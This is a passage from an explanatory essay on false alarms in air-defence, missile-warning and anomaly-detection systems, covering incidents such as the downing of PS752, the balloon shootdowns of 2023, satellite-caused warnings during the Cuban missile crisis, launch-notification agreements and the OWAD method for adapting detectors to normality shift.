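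The reports that the aircraft was descending were harder to dismiss. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last one may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. They found no negligence and recommended no punishment.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

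On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner about five minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at American positions in Iraq, and its air defences were waiting for a counterstrike.

This time the military knew about the flight in advance. Its air-defence coordination centre had cleared the airliner to depart, according to AINonline's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020). But the missile unit had recently moved, and its crew had apparently failed to realign the equipment that showed where targets were. Iran's investigators put the error at 107 degrees, while the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives 105.

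An error of that size made an ordinary departure look like an attack. An aircraft exactly southeast of the unit has a bearing of 135 degrees, and adding 105 gives 240 degrees, which is roughly southwest. The airliner was coming from the airport in the southeast but appeared to be coming from the direction of Iraq. The distance between its true position and its displayed position would have been:

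displacement = 2 × distance from the radar × sin(error / 2)

An error of 105 degrees shifts an aircraft's apparent position by about 1.6 times its distance from the radar. An aircraft 20 km away would appear about 32 km from its true position, so even a perfect list of departures would not have explained it.

The misalignment went uncorrected for six hours. It would have rotated every track by the same angle, so the crew could have found it by comparing any airliner on their screen with a known departure. Four airliners had left the airport shortly before Flight 752.

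Iran's final report blamed the operator's mistake, according to Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021). Iran also said that the operator fired without the required approval, and the Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted this. But the team argued that Iran had placed missile units on high alert beside an international airport and kept the airspace open without warning airlines. Iran's only precaution was to require military clearance before takeoff. The Canadian account is more convincing because it explains how one unit's error could destroy an airliner the military had already cleared. However, the team relied partly on classified information and had no access to the witnesses or the crash site.

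### The objects of February 2023

In late January and early February 2023, a large Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over Alaska, Canada and the contiguous United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. NORAD then looked harder for similar objects. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that radars normally filter out slow objects to remove clutter such as birds, and that NORAD had adjusted these filters, which it calls velocity gates.

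More small, slow objects duly appeared. American fighters shot down one off Alaska on 10 February, one over Yukon in Canada on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. The number of objects that staff see depends on the filter as well as on the sky:

objects on the screen = objects in the sky × share that passes the filter

Suppose 1,000 small balloons are aloft and the filter lets through 1 percent of them, so staff see ten. If engineers loosen the filter to let through 10 percent, staff see 100, and it looks as if somebody has launched many more balloons. President Joe Biden said on 16 February that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky. Intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

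Fighter pilots inspected the objects before the shootdowns but could not identify them. A jet passes a nearly stationary balloon in seconds, so even visual inspection, the best of the five checks, works poorly on such a target. Searchers gave up without recovering any debris, so nobody could confirm what the objects were. An Illinois hobby club lost contact with a small balloon near Alaska at about the time of the Yukon shootdown, but no connection has been proven.

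Officials justified the shootdowns mainly by the danger to airliners, since two of the objects were at about 40,000 feet and the third at about 20,000. That danger did not depend on hostile intent, so the three shootdowns were not simply responses to a false alarm of attack. But weather services release more than a thousand balloons a day, and collisions are very rare. Changing the filter was reasonable because NORAD had missed earlier Chinese balloons. The mistake was to act on the new tracks before anyone had worked out what harmless objects the old filter had been hiding.

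### A laser at El Paso

In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection used a high-energy laser near El Paso, Texas, to shoot down what it believed was a Mexican drug cartel's drone. An unnamed official said the target now appeared to be a party balloon, according to Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). The government said publicly that a cartel drone had entered American airspace and that the authorities had neutralised it. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this did not match what Congress had heard.

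The closure of El Paso's airspace on the night of 10 February is certain, but the report of a balloon comes from one anonymous source. Expecting a drone was understandable, because a small object near the southern border could easily be one. Funk (2026) reports in *Congress let more law enforcement agencies to down rogue drones* that officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of that border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. But those figures do not measure how often a balloon looks like a drone.

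### The shots at Borris

On the evening of 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris firing range in western Denmark fired 43 shots at what they took for a drone. Unexplained drone activity over Danish and Norwegian installations had made people nervous. The military's first report put the shots at 20:20, about ten minutes after a Norwegian airliner had passed overhead.

Residents remembered the shooting differently. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026) describes evidence that the broadcaster TV 2 gathered, including a resident's message, sent at 20:09, that soldiers had just shot at a plane. According to flight data, the airliner was over the range at 2,800 metres between 20:06 and 20:07. On 1 October 2026 the head of the army, Peter Boysen, changed the stated time of the shots to between 20:06 and 20:08, according to *Forsvaret indrømmer* (Lassen, 2026).

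The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026) reports that the military still holds that the targets were probably drones, and that the soldiers insist they did not fire at an aircraft. In another report, *Mystiske hendelser ved dansk militærleir*, Hole (2026) mentions a drone that allegedly dropped two small objects at a Danish military camp, and a high-speed chase after a black van. If accurate, such reports make drones more plausible, but they do not identify what the soldiers were aiming at.

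An observer on the ground can't easily judge the distance of a moving light at night. The airliner, a Dash 8-400, has a wingspan of about 28 metres, so at a height of 2,800 metres it looks as wide as a one-metre drone 100 metres away. If it was flying at 130 metres a second, it also crossed the sky at the same rate as that drone would at less than 5 metres a second. Soldiers who expected a small drone nearby could therefore have mistaken the airliner's lights for one.

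The soldiers are now known to have fired while the airliner was passing over the range. Their target is still unknown, but the correction removed the ten-minute gap, which was the best argument that it could not have been the airliner. First official accounts of such incidents generally deserve caution. In 1988 Admiral Crowe at first said that Flight 655 was diving, was outside its normal corridor and was flying faster than 500 miles an hour. The investigation contradicted him on all three points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

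### Birds in Lithuania and a balloon in Israel

On 13 September 2026, Lithuanian authorities told people in and around Vilnius to take shelter after radar contacts that looked like a drone. NATO fighters went to look and found a flock of birds, and nobody fired. The alert lasted 38 minutes, according to Daily Baltic's *Fighters identify radar contacts as flock of birds in Lithuania* (2026), and Xinhua's *Air alert in Vilnius lifted* (2026) adds that Vilnius Airport suspended flights until about 13:52. These precautions were disruptive but reversible, and the inspection settled what the contacts were.

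On 10 October an object crossed into northern Israel from Lebanon and set off drone alerts. After three days the Israeli military judged that it was most likely a balloon or another device kept aloft by hot air, and possibly harmless (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF*). The military ruled out a drone but had not found the object and did not know where it came from. It has not published its tracking data, so outsiders can't check how firmly the evidence rules out a drone.

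The alarm was one of several. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF*, reports of false detections and interceptions had increased, and the military was investigating interceptor launches at suspicious objects near its troops in southern Lebanon.

### Filters can hide real drones

Some of these alarms turn out to be real. On the night of 11 November 2026, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus. *‘A restless and difficult night’ in the Baltics* (Euronews, 2026) reports that NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot it down, and that four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons had been moving towards the border. If staff had dismissed every slow contact that night as a balloon, they would have been right about most of them but missed all four drones.

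Filters that remove birds carry the same risk. Many radars measure only how fast an object is approaching or receding:

measured speed = true speed × cos(angle between its path and the line to the radar)

A radar might filter out everything with a measured speed below 12 metres a second. A drone flying at 40 metres a second, at an angle of 75 degrees to the line of sight, has a measured speed of about 10 metres a second, so the filter would remove it. A bird flying straight at the radar at 15 metres a second would get through. Lowering the limit to 8 metres a second would recover the drone but also let in many more birds.

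It would be better to keep the slow tracks in a separate record than to delete them. Software could then look for behaviour that is unusual for birds, such as a long straight course towards an airbase, and staff could search the record after an incident. Engineers could also use the record to learn which harmless objects a looser filter would reveal before they changed the filter. The record would not help where a drone and a bird behave alike, and somebody would still have to check it.

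### When should rules require a look?

Lithuania's peacetime rules require its forces to identify a target visually before destroying it, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian fighter nearly fired on ultralight, army chief says* (2026). The army chief, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said that cameras or fighters are necessary to tell a threat from birds, a balloon, a paraglider or an ultralight (a very small, light aircraft). He was speaking after a fighter came close to firing on an ultralight in the spring of 2026.

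Israel's military accepts more errors to decide faster. It told Ben Kimon that "the difference between a drone and a bird is very small" and that its forces must decide quickly because they cannot take risks with a potential threat. Under the threshold rule, both positions can be reasonable. A contact near Israeli troops in Lebanon is far more likely to be an armed drone than one over Vilnius in peacetime, so weaker evidence can justify firing in Lebanon. But weak evidence does not justify firing when there is time to get better evidence.

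The time available is roughly:

time to identify = (distance at detection − distance at which it can do harm) / closing speed

The first row of this table uses figures from the Flight 655 investigation, with 13 nautical miles as the maximum range of the missile the crew feared. The other two rows are invented.

| Object | Distance left | Closing speed | Time to identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, as a suspected fighter | 34 nautical miles | about 5 nautical miles a minute | about 7 minutes |
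| Drone 60 km from its target | 60 km | 50 metres a second | 20 minutes |
| Balloon 60 km from a city | 60 km | 15 metres a second | 67 minutes |

There is nearly always time to look at a balloon, and usually time to look again. A fighter already on patrol might reach a drone in 20 minutes. A ship without air cover may be unable to inspect a fast aircraft visually, and Rogers had only about half of the seven minutes because nobody alerted him sooner. A sensible rule would require visual identification whenever it is possible in the time available, and specify in advance what other evidence is enough when it is not.

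Requiring visual identification also has drawbacks. Clouds can hide the target, fighters are expensive to keep ready, and the delay could let an armed drone through. But the November drone is weak evidence for dropping the rule, because the NATO pilots had identified it but failed to shoot it down.

The American investigators of 1988 also considered visual identification the only sure way to tell airliners from hostile aircraft, but the United States had too few fighters in the Gulf to provide it continuously. They proposed telling Iran that American forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Height is a useful sign because an attacker gives up some advantage by staying high. But Flight 655's assigned altitude was 14,000 feet, so the proposal would have made a normal short flight suspicious unless it climbed over land first, as the investigators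 wanted. General Crist rejected the message to Iran because the international aviation body was already handling the matter.

### Sharing the sky with civil aviation

Asking someone who knew the aircraft's identity could have corrected most of the airliner errors. In 1988 air traffic controllers at Bandar Abbas knew which aircraft had taken off, but American ships had too few civil-band radios to monitor the emergency frequency and talk to controllers at the same time. The controllers did not warn Flight 655 about the gun battle ahead. The ships had received their first list of airline schedules only five days before the shootdown, and a schedule, unlike live contact with controllers, could not show that the flight was 27 minutes late.

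At Borris, a soldier with access to a live display of flight data could have seen that an airliner was overhead before firing. The display would not have ruled out a drone in the same part of the sky, but the airliner's presence would have been reason enough to hold fire. A controller who knew about the shooting could also have kept aircraft away.

Iran had a procedure for clearing individual flights in 2020, but a missile unit still fired on a cleared airliner. Coordination works only if the clearance information reaches the person who can fire, in a form they can match to the tracks on their screen. Closing the airspace is safer because it keeps airliners on the ground.

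Closing airspace also requires coordination. At El Paso, the Federal Aviation Administration, which controls American civil airspace, grounded flights because it worried the laser could endanger airliners, according to Funk's anonymous sources. One of them said the border agency had used the laser without coordinating with the aviation authority. The authority announced a ten-day closure without first telling the city or the airport, then lifted it within hours. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

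Since the near miss with the ultralight, Lithuania's army and its air navigation company, Oro navigacija, have refined their procedures for closing airspace quickly. A fast closure makes identification crews' work easier because most of the harmless aircraft leave. Anything still flying is then more suspicious, but only if its pilot could have heard about the closure. Birds and balloons will stay, and an ultralight pilot who has not heard may too, so there is good reason to keep requiring crews to identify objects by sight after the airspace closes.

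## Keeping track of new satellites and announced rocket launches

Missile-warning staff cannot clear satellites out of orbit the way authorities can close airspace, so they rule out objects that match a catalogue of known satellites or a schedule of announced launches and concentrate on whatever is left. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an American radar crew had to work without such a catalogue or schedule.

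### The Moorestown alarm

The BMEWS radars faced north, so the United States could not detect missiles launched from Cuba. The Air Force hurriedly turned three other radars towards the island in a project called Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes at length from Scott Sagan's history of the project, which draws on the radar crews' logbooks. The first radar, at Moorestown in New Jersey, began watching Cuba on 24 October. Its crew expected to detect a missile at most about five minutes before it hit the southern United States.

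On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American radar crew detected a Titan II missile that the Air Force had launched from Florida on a test flight over the Atlantic. Nobody had told the crew about the test, and they needed a few tense minutes to see that the missile was heading southeast and would not land in the United States. The Pentagon had already postponed another test, due on 24 October, because the missile would have flown over Cuba and might have alarmed the forces there, but apparently nobody had considered that tests might also alarm American radar crews. An Air Force colonel flew to Florida to arrange advance notice, and test launches seem to have caused no further alarms during the crisis.

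Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, the crew at Moorestown reported to NORAD that a nuclear attack was under way and that a missile would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2015 fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the crew had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The report alerted all of NORAD, but 9:02 passed without an explosion before anyone took further action.

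The crew should have known that the satellite was coming, but the facility that normally told them about satellite passes was doing other work because of the crisis. No second radar could check the report. The radar at Laredo, Texas, did not start until later that day, and the one at Thomasville, Alabama, joined on 30 October, according to *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and colleagues.

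This is a mixed case because of the test tape, since a simulated attack can cause a false alarm without any satellite. But late that afternoon, operators at Laredo also mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, which they trusted more, and Moorestown did not correct them. Both radars had helped maintain the satellite catalogue before the crisis, and the Air Force took them off that work just when warning crews needed the catalogue.

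### How to subtract a satellite

A warning system can recognise satellites in four steps:

1. Radars and telescopes measure an object's position several times. Software works out its orbit and stores it in the catalogue.
2. The software uses the stored orbit to predict when and where the object will cross each radar's beam.
3. When a radar detects something, the software looks for a prediction close to it. If it finds one, it labels the detection as that satellite.
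4. If it finds none, it extends the object's path to see whether the object will hit the Earth.

Modern warning radars help build the catalogue they rely on. Hayes quotes the American missile warning instruction, SI 534-16, which assigns the radars in Alaska and on Cape Cod primarily to warn of missile attack and secondarily to track satellites.

The fourth step works even for a satellite that nobody has catalogued, because a satellite's path misses the Earth and a ballistic missile's does not. But the difference can be small. If an object is moving horizontally at a distance *r* from the Earth's centre, it will come down within half an orbit if its speed is below this limit, ignoring air resistance:

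limit = √(2μR / (r(r + R)))

Here *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and μ is a constant for the Earth's gravity, 398,600 km³/s². At a height of 550 km, a satellite in a circular orbit travels at 7.59 km/s and the limit is 7.43 km/s, a difference of about 2 percent. At 200 km the difference is 0.8 percent, or 60 metres a second. A radar that sees a low object briefly may not measure its motion accurately enough to tell whether its speed is above or below the limit.

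This may help explain the Mount Hebo alarm of October 1979. The rocket body that set it off was about to fall back to Earth, and Hart and Goldwater write that the radar reported both a launch and an impact.

SI 534-16 warns that an object in "the known satellite population" could resemble a launch and lead the system or an operator to notify the command centres. It treats this kind of false report as unavoidable. A catalogue match shows that an object is where a known satellite should be, but not what the satellite is for, so it does not prove that the object is harmless.

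### How many objects are in orbit?

Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026), which the astronomer Jonathan McDowell maintains, gives these figures for 26 November 2026:

| Objects in orbit | Number |
|---|---|
| Active Starlink satellites | 11,177 |
| Other active satellites that can manoeuvre | 3,844 |
| Active satellites that cannot manoeuvre | 2,295 |
| Dead satellites | 3,091 |
| Rocket stages | 2,073 |
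| Satellite components | 1,551 |
| Catalogued debris | 11,132 |
| Total | 35,163 |

Starlink, SpaceX's internet service, accounts for almost two-thirds of active satellites. SpaceX launched 3,180 satellites in 2025 and another 865 by 27 March 2026 (Forrester, 2026, *SpaceX*). Worldwide, there were more than 300 orbital launches in 2025, or nearly one a day.

Re-entries are increasing too. In late 2025 McDowell estimated that one or two Starlink satellites fell back into the atmosphere each day. If a constellation of 11,177 satellites stayed the same size and each satellite lasted five years, about six would come down every day.

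The United States is also building a constellation to detect and track missiles. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes plans for at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, each of which will need replacing after about five years. With 500 satellites, about 100 would be launched and 100 would re-enter every year. Russian and Chinese radar crews will have to recognise these satellites as well.

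### A new constellation on the radar

A rocket typically releases more than 20 Starlink satellites together in a low orbit. They spread out into a line, called a train, and raise their orbits over the following weeks. At first the catalogue has no entries for them. They are also close together, so the software can easily assign one satellite's measurements to its neighbour's orbit.

Suppose a radar detects each of 20,000 objects four times a day, and 99.9 percent of these 80,000 passes match objects in the catalogue. That leaves 80 unmatched passes a day. A launch of 28 new satellites adds 112 more, which raises traffic by 0.14 percent but more than doubles the number of unmatched passes until the catalogue includes the new satellites. Few of these should look like missiles, because the test of whether a path hits the Earth will rule out nearly all of them. Staff can reduce the work further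 if the satellite operator sends them the planned orbits before the launch.

Once the satellites reach their final orbits, manoeuvres make their catalogue entries out of date. A small push along the direction of travel changes how long a satellite takes to circle the Earth, so its distance from the predicted position keeps growing:

distance from prediction ≈ 3 × change in speed × time since the manoeuvre

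A velocity change of only 5 centimetres a second puts a satellite about 13 km from its predicted position after a day. If the software accepts matches only within 5 km, it will lose the satellite in about nine hours, unless a new measurement or a message from the operator arrives first.

Starlink satellites made 148,696 manoeuvres to avoid collisions between June and November 2025, or more than 800 a day, according to *SpaceX 148696 Starlink collision maneuvers in 6 months ending Nov 30*. In the same period, SpaceX complained about the orbit predictions that other operators share. Some gave "physically implausible trajectories", including suborbital paths, the kind a ballistic missile follows, for satellites in stable circular orbits. A warning radar would still measure the satellite's true path, but software that relied on the false prediction would fail to match that path to the satellite.

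Re-entry times are difficult to predict because the density of the upper atmosphere varies and the drag on a tumbling object keeps changing. As a rule of thumb, a prediction can be wrong by about 20 percent of the time remaining. A prediction made six hours before re-entry could therefore be off by more than an hour, and in an hour the object travels most of the way round the Earth. The object is also low and slowing down, which makes its path harder to distinguish from a missile's.

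### Known effects of constellations

Members of the public often misidentify Starlink trains, and airline pilots have done so too. In 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates unidentified sightings reported that it was tracing an increasing number of them to Starlink. These well-documented errors come from people looking at lights, whereas missile-warning radars work from measured paths.

Governments and companies have also argued about close approaches. China told the United Nations in 2021 that its space station had twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, and the United States replied that it had found no significant risk of collision. In December 2025 SpaceX said that a satellite from a Chinese rocket had passed within about 200 metres of a Starlink satellite and that nobody had coordinated the launch with SpaceX. The Chinese launch company replied that the approach happened almost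 48 hours after the rocket released its satellites. These disputes show how poorly operators share data, but neither side in either dispute reported a missile attack.

No public record shows a satellite constellation causing a missile-attack warning. The known alarms from objects in orbit, such as those of 1961, 1962 and 1979, came from satellites, fragments or a rocket body long before large constellations existed.

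This is only weak evidence that no such alarm has occurred. NORAD's figures for warning conferences are public only up to 1983, and military records can leave out alarms. The official report on Falling Leaves mentioned no serious false warnings, but Kelly recounts that Sagan found at least three in the logbooks and other records. Better evidence is that most constellation satellites follow regular orbits that clearly miss the Earth, and that the radars have had years to adapt to them.

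A more plausible danger is that many satellites change their behaviour at once during a crisis. One might break up, or an operator might lower hundreds of them together while its messages are not getting through. News of such events can also arrive late. When a Soviet satellite exploded in orbit on 24 October 1962, American tracking stations did not receive word of its debris until 31 October. The British astronomer Bernard Lovell later wrote that the explosion had led the United States to believe a massive missile attack was under way. No released NORAD log confirms this, so it remains unproven.

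### Servicing satellites and weapons

Some satellites are built to approach others. In February 2020 an American servicing vehicle attached itself to Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running out of fuel, and took over its steering. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite into a higher orbit. A vehicle that can do this could also drag away or damage a working satellite.

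Missile-warning satellites are obvious targets. Most American ones orbit about 22,000 miles up and stay above the same point on Earth. GAO notes that they are vulnerable because they are few and predictable. Losing one could also remove the infrared half of dual phenomenology over part of the world. An unfamiliar satellite approaching one of them may therefore look to a warning centre like the first step of a nuclear attack.

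The ability to approach and grip another satellite is a poor sign of hostility, because a repair vehicle needs it too. The owner's consent is much better evidence of intent. Intelsat had hired the vehicle that approached its satellite, and an attacker could not easily fake such a contract. But consent helps only with servicing, because inspection satellites, which both the United States and Russia operate, often approach without an invitation. Early in 2020, two Russian satellites that Russia described as inspectors followed an American reconnaissance satellite. In July, one of them released an object at high speed. The United States called this a weapons test, which Russia denied.

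Researchers are developing software that learns a satellite's usual manoeuvres, known as its pattern of life, and flags departures from it. In 2024 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a public competition for software that labels these patterns for satellites in high orbits. The labels describe what a satellite is doing, such as holding its position or drifting, and analysts judge its purpose.

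Constellations in low orbit make this harder because they contain so many satellites. More than 15,000 active satellites can manoeuvre. If software wrongly flagged each of them once every 1,000 days, analysts would still get about 15 false flags a day.

Comparing a satellite with others in its constellation should prevent many false alarms. In January 2026 SpaceX announced that it would lower about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 to 480 km. A detector that compared each satellite only with its own past could flag all of them, but one that compared it with its neighbours could recognise that they were moving together. A single satellite that left its group to approach a military satellite would then stand out.

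An attacker could defeat this by making a hostile satellite behave like its neighbours until the last moment. Researchers also have no confirmed attack from within a commercial constellation to test their software on. They can simulate one, but the detection rate will depend on how they imagine the attacker would move. A flag is therefore weak evidence of an attack, though it is a good reason to look more closely or call the operator.

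### Launch categories in SI 534-16

Satellites stay in orbit long enough for staff to learn their paths, but a rocket launch may be over in half an hour. Staff therefore need to know about it beforehand. SI 534-16 sorts domestic and "cooperative" launches into three types, according to Hayes:

| Launch | Could it become a reportable event? | Do the sensors detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Yes | Probably |
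| Type 2 | No | Probably |
| Type 3, research rockets | Not specified | Not expected, but possible |

The instruction counts planned launches from the United States or Canada, or from their platforms, as domestic missile events. It also counts scheduled foreign launches from their test ranges and the controlled return of American crewed spacecraft, such as the Space Shuttle.

These categories let staff prepare for a launch without ignoring it. Even when a schedule explains why a rocket took off, staff still have to track the rocket to see where it will land, because a friendly rocket can go off course. In November 1960, parts of a failed American Thor rocket fell on Cuba and reportedly killed a cow.

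Most research rockets, the third type, are small, so operators can reasonably expect not to detect them. But a large one may then surprise them more than a missile test would, as apparently happened to Russian staff in 1995. It would be safer to classify each rocket by its planned height and path, since these determine what a radar will detect.

### Agreements to share information

There are four main ways for countries and companies to tell each other about launches and satellites:

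| Arrangement | What participants provide | When | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement, 1988 | Planned date, launch area and impact area of strategic ballistic missiles launched from land or submarines | At least 24 hours before launch | The United States and Russia |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Class of rocket, time window, launch area and direction for ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch, with no fixed minimum | More than 140 states, but not China, Iran, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan |
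| Joint US–Russian data centre, agreed in 2000 | Launches detected by each country's warning system | Soon after detection | Nobody, because it never opened |
| Orbit-data sharing | Measured orbits, predicted orbits and planned manoeuvres | Continuously | The US Space Force, SpaceX and many other operators |

The 1988 agreement is legally binding, and the two governments send their notices through special communication centres that operate around the clock. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving these notices although it was suspending New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START, which expired in February 2026. The notices matter because an unannounced test of a long-range missile is among the launches most likely to cause alarm.

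The Hague Code covers more countries and includes space rockets, but it is a political commitment, and some members comply better than others. A research rocket like Norway's in 1995 falls outside the wording of both agreements because it was neither a ballistic missile nor a rocket for placing satellites in orbit. Governments can still announce such launches, as Norway did.

The joint data centre would have gone further by having Russian and American officers sit together in Moscow and compare what their countries' sensors had detected. Officers from both countries had already tried this in Colorado around New Year 2000, when their governments feared that computers would misread the date and produce false warnings. Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on the permanent centre in June 2000, but disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations later worsened.

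Such a centre could have helped a Russian officer ask about an unfamiliar rocket within minutes. Its value in a real crisis is less certain, because an American officer might call a launch harmless to hide an attack, or without knowing about one. Raw sensor data would be more persuasive than an assurance, though Russian staff would want to compare it with their own data.

Sharing orbit data is mostly voluntary. A United Nations convention in force since 1976 requires its members to register the satellites they launch and give their basic orbits, but only "as soon as practicable". A radar crew needs this data on the day of the launch and after each manoeuvre. The US Space Force publishes much of its catalogue and accepts operators' orbit predictions, and SpaceX shares its own predictions. Military satellites are a lasting gap because governments have good reasons to hide where some of them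 are.

### How notice fails

A notice has to pass through several offices before it reaches the person watching the screen. In 1962 the Air Force knew about its own Titan launch, and somebody knew the satellite's orbit, but neither fact reached Moorestown in time. The crew later recommended a procedure for giving every radar immediate launch and final countdown information on request. This is better than a message sent days earlier, because launches can be delayed. Under the 1988 agreement a notice stays valid for four days, so a test can take place three days late without a new notice.

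A launch can also happen outside its announced period. North Korea told Japan that it would launch a satellite between 22 November and 1 December 2023, then launched it late on 21 November. Sometimes a country warns only some others. When China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, it told the United States beforehand, but Japan said it had received no notice of a missile test.

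Failures like these become more dangerous as notification improves. Suppose that staff receive notice of 95 percent of harmless launches, and that 95 percent of attacks come without notice. An attack is then 19 times as likely as a harmless launch to come without notice. If staff receive notice of 99 percent of harmless launches, the ratio rises to 95. Staff are surprised less often, but a harmless launch whose notice was lost looks more like an attack. They should therefore have a direct line to the likely launch sites and use it before they treat a missing notice as evidence of attack.

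An attacker could also send a false notice and present the first missile as a test. In the example above, a launch that matches a notice is about 19 times as likely under a harmless cause as under an attack. If every attacker sent a false notice, staff would learn almost nothing from a match.

But a false notice has drawbacks for the attacker. The other side learns where and when to look, and other countries often send ships and aircraft to observe missile tests. The attacker also has to announce a path and an impact area. A missile aimed elsewhere will depart from them, and extra missiles will not match a notice for one. Staff can make the trick harder by treating a launch as the announced one only if the number of rockets, the launch site, the time and the direction all match the notice, and by tracking each rocket until they know where it will land.

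## Updating the detector and the threat model as normal activity changes

Satellite catalogues and launch notices help with harmless activity that somebody announces. Much ordinary activity changes without any announcement, and staff may first learn of it from a rise in false alarms. They then have to decide whether to change the detector, knowing that a change that removes false alarms can also make it miss attacks. A careful update has six steps:

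1. Notice the change by comparing recent alarms and scores with those from a normal period.
2. Find the cause, starting with recent changes to the detector and its sensors.
3. Label a few cases as harmless or hostile, using evidence other than the detector's own score.
4. Choose the narrowest remedy that deals with the cause.
5. Test the remedy on the new harmless activity, on older harmless activity and on stored attacks.
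6. Keep the means to undo it. Staff should save the old version, and also the raw observations, so that they can later check what the new version let through.

### Noticing a change

Suppose a detector normally raises an average of four false alarms a week. If they occur independently, the chance of exactly *k* in one week is:

P(k) = e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!

The probability of getting 13 or more false alarms in a week by chance is 0.00027, or about 3 in 10,000, so something has almost certainly changed. Nine or more would occur by chance about once a year, so a week like that gives little reason to rebuild anything.

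A weekly limit of 13 is slow to detect smaller changes. If the average doubled from four to eight a week, only about one week in 16 would reach the limit. Four-week totals work better. At an average of four a week, a four-week total of 32 or more is just as unlikely as a weekly count of 13 or more, but if the average doubled, about half of all four-week periods would reach 32.

Two weeks in a row without a false alarm would be equally unlikely. Staff should investigate if this happens, because the cause could be a broken sensor or an update that made the detector accept too much activity as normal.

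These figures don't hold if one event causes many alarms. A single backup job can set off ten in a night, so staff should count separate causes. They also need to allow for the number of detectors. In a company with 500 detectors, one would raise 13 alarms in a week about once every seven weeks by chance alone.

### From a count to a cause

A count of false alarms should include only alarms that have been investigated, since a rise in uninvestigated alarms could come from an attack. Even a confirmed rise in false alarms can come from new sensors, new outside activity or new criteria for raising an alarm, and each cause needs a different response. It makes sense to check the detector first, because a looser filter can reveal objects that were there all along, as NORAD's radar change did in 2023.

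Labels help to confirm the cause. Suppose staff examine 30 of the extra alarms and find that a new backup program caused them all while doing its job. This is convincing evidence of the cause, but with a sample this small, up to about 10 percent of such alarms could still be hostile. A few labels can therefore justify a narrow remedy, such as recognising that program on that server, but they are weak grounds for ignoring all bulk encryption.

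### Normality shift and OWAD

A change in what ordinary, harmless activity looks like to a detector is called normality shift. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, define it as a change, among normal observations, in:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Here *x* is an observation and *y* is its label. The first factor changes when a familiar activity becomes more or less common. The second changes when the same kind of observation comes to mean something different, for example when bulk encryption at night becomes routine. Nobody can measure the second factor directly, so the paper's system, OWAD, monitors the scores that an anomaly detector gives to normal activity. It does not detect changes that leave those scores the same.

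OWAD first calibrates the detector's scores. Many detectors give almost everything a score between 0.9 and 1, where 1 means most normal, and these scores don't correspond closely to probabilities. OWAD replaces each score with the share of known normal observations that score lower. An observation with a calibrated score of 0.8 therefore looks more normal than 80 percent of the known normal observations. Calibration spreads the scores of old normal observations evenly between 0 and 1, which makes a change in the scores of new ones easier to detect.

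Next, OWAD sorts the old and new scores into bands and measures how much the two distributions differ:

difference = sum over all bands of new share × ln(new share / old share)

If each of five bands held 20 percent of the old scores, and the new shares are 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the difference is about 0.25. To test whether chance could explain this, OWAD mixes the old and new observations, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. It reports a shift if fewer than 5 percent of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one. At that threshold, staff running the test weekly would get two or three false reports a year. The test needs no labels, but attacks among the new observations can also cause it to report a shift.

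OWAD then selects observations for an analyst to label. It looks for a set of old observations and as few new ones as possible that together reproduce the new distribution. The analyst labels only the new observations in this set and removes any attacks. The old observations left out of the set represent activity that is no longer normal.

Finally, OWAD retrains the detector while protecting what is still valid. It minimises:

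ordinary training error + λ × sum of Ωᵢ × (new θᵢ − old θᵢ)²

Each θᵢ is one of the network's weights, and Ωᵢ measures how much that weight matters for the old observations that OWAD kept. Changing an important weight therefore adds a large penalty, while weights that mattered only for outdated activity can change freely. Without such protection, a network can lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

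### What OWAD achieved

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on ten years of network traffic, 214 days of supercomputer logs and 58 days of login records. The supercomputer results below come from the first check after training, when each method could use labels for up to 30 percent of the new data:

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 2,404 | 135 |
| Retraining on old and new data | 2,238 | 233 |
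| UNLEARN, which learns from past errors | 3,350 | 105 |
| TRANSCENDENT, which looks for samples that have drifted | 1,508 | 552 |
| OWAD | 1,491 | 120 |

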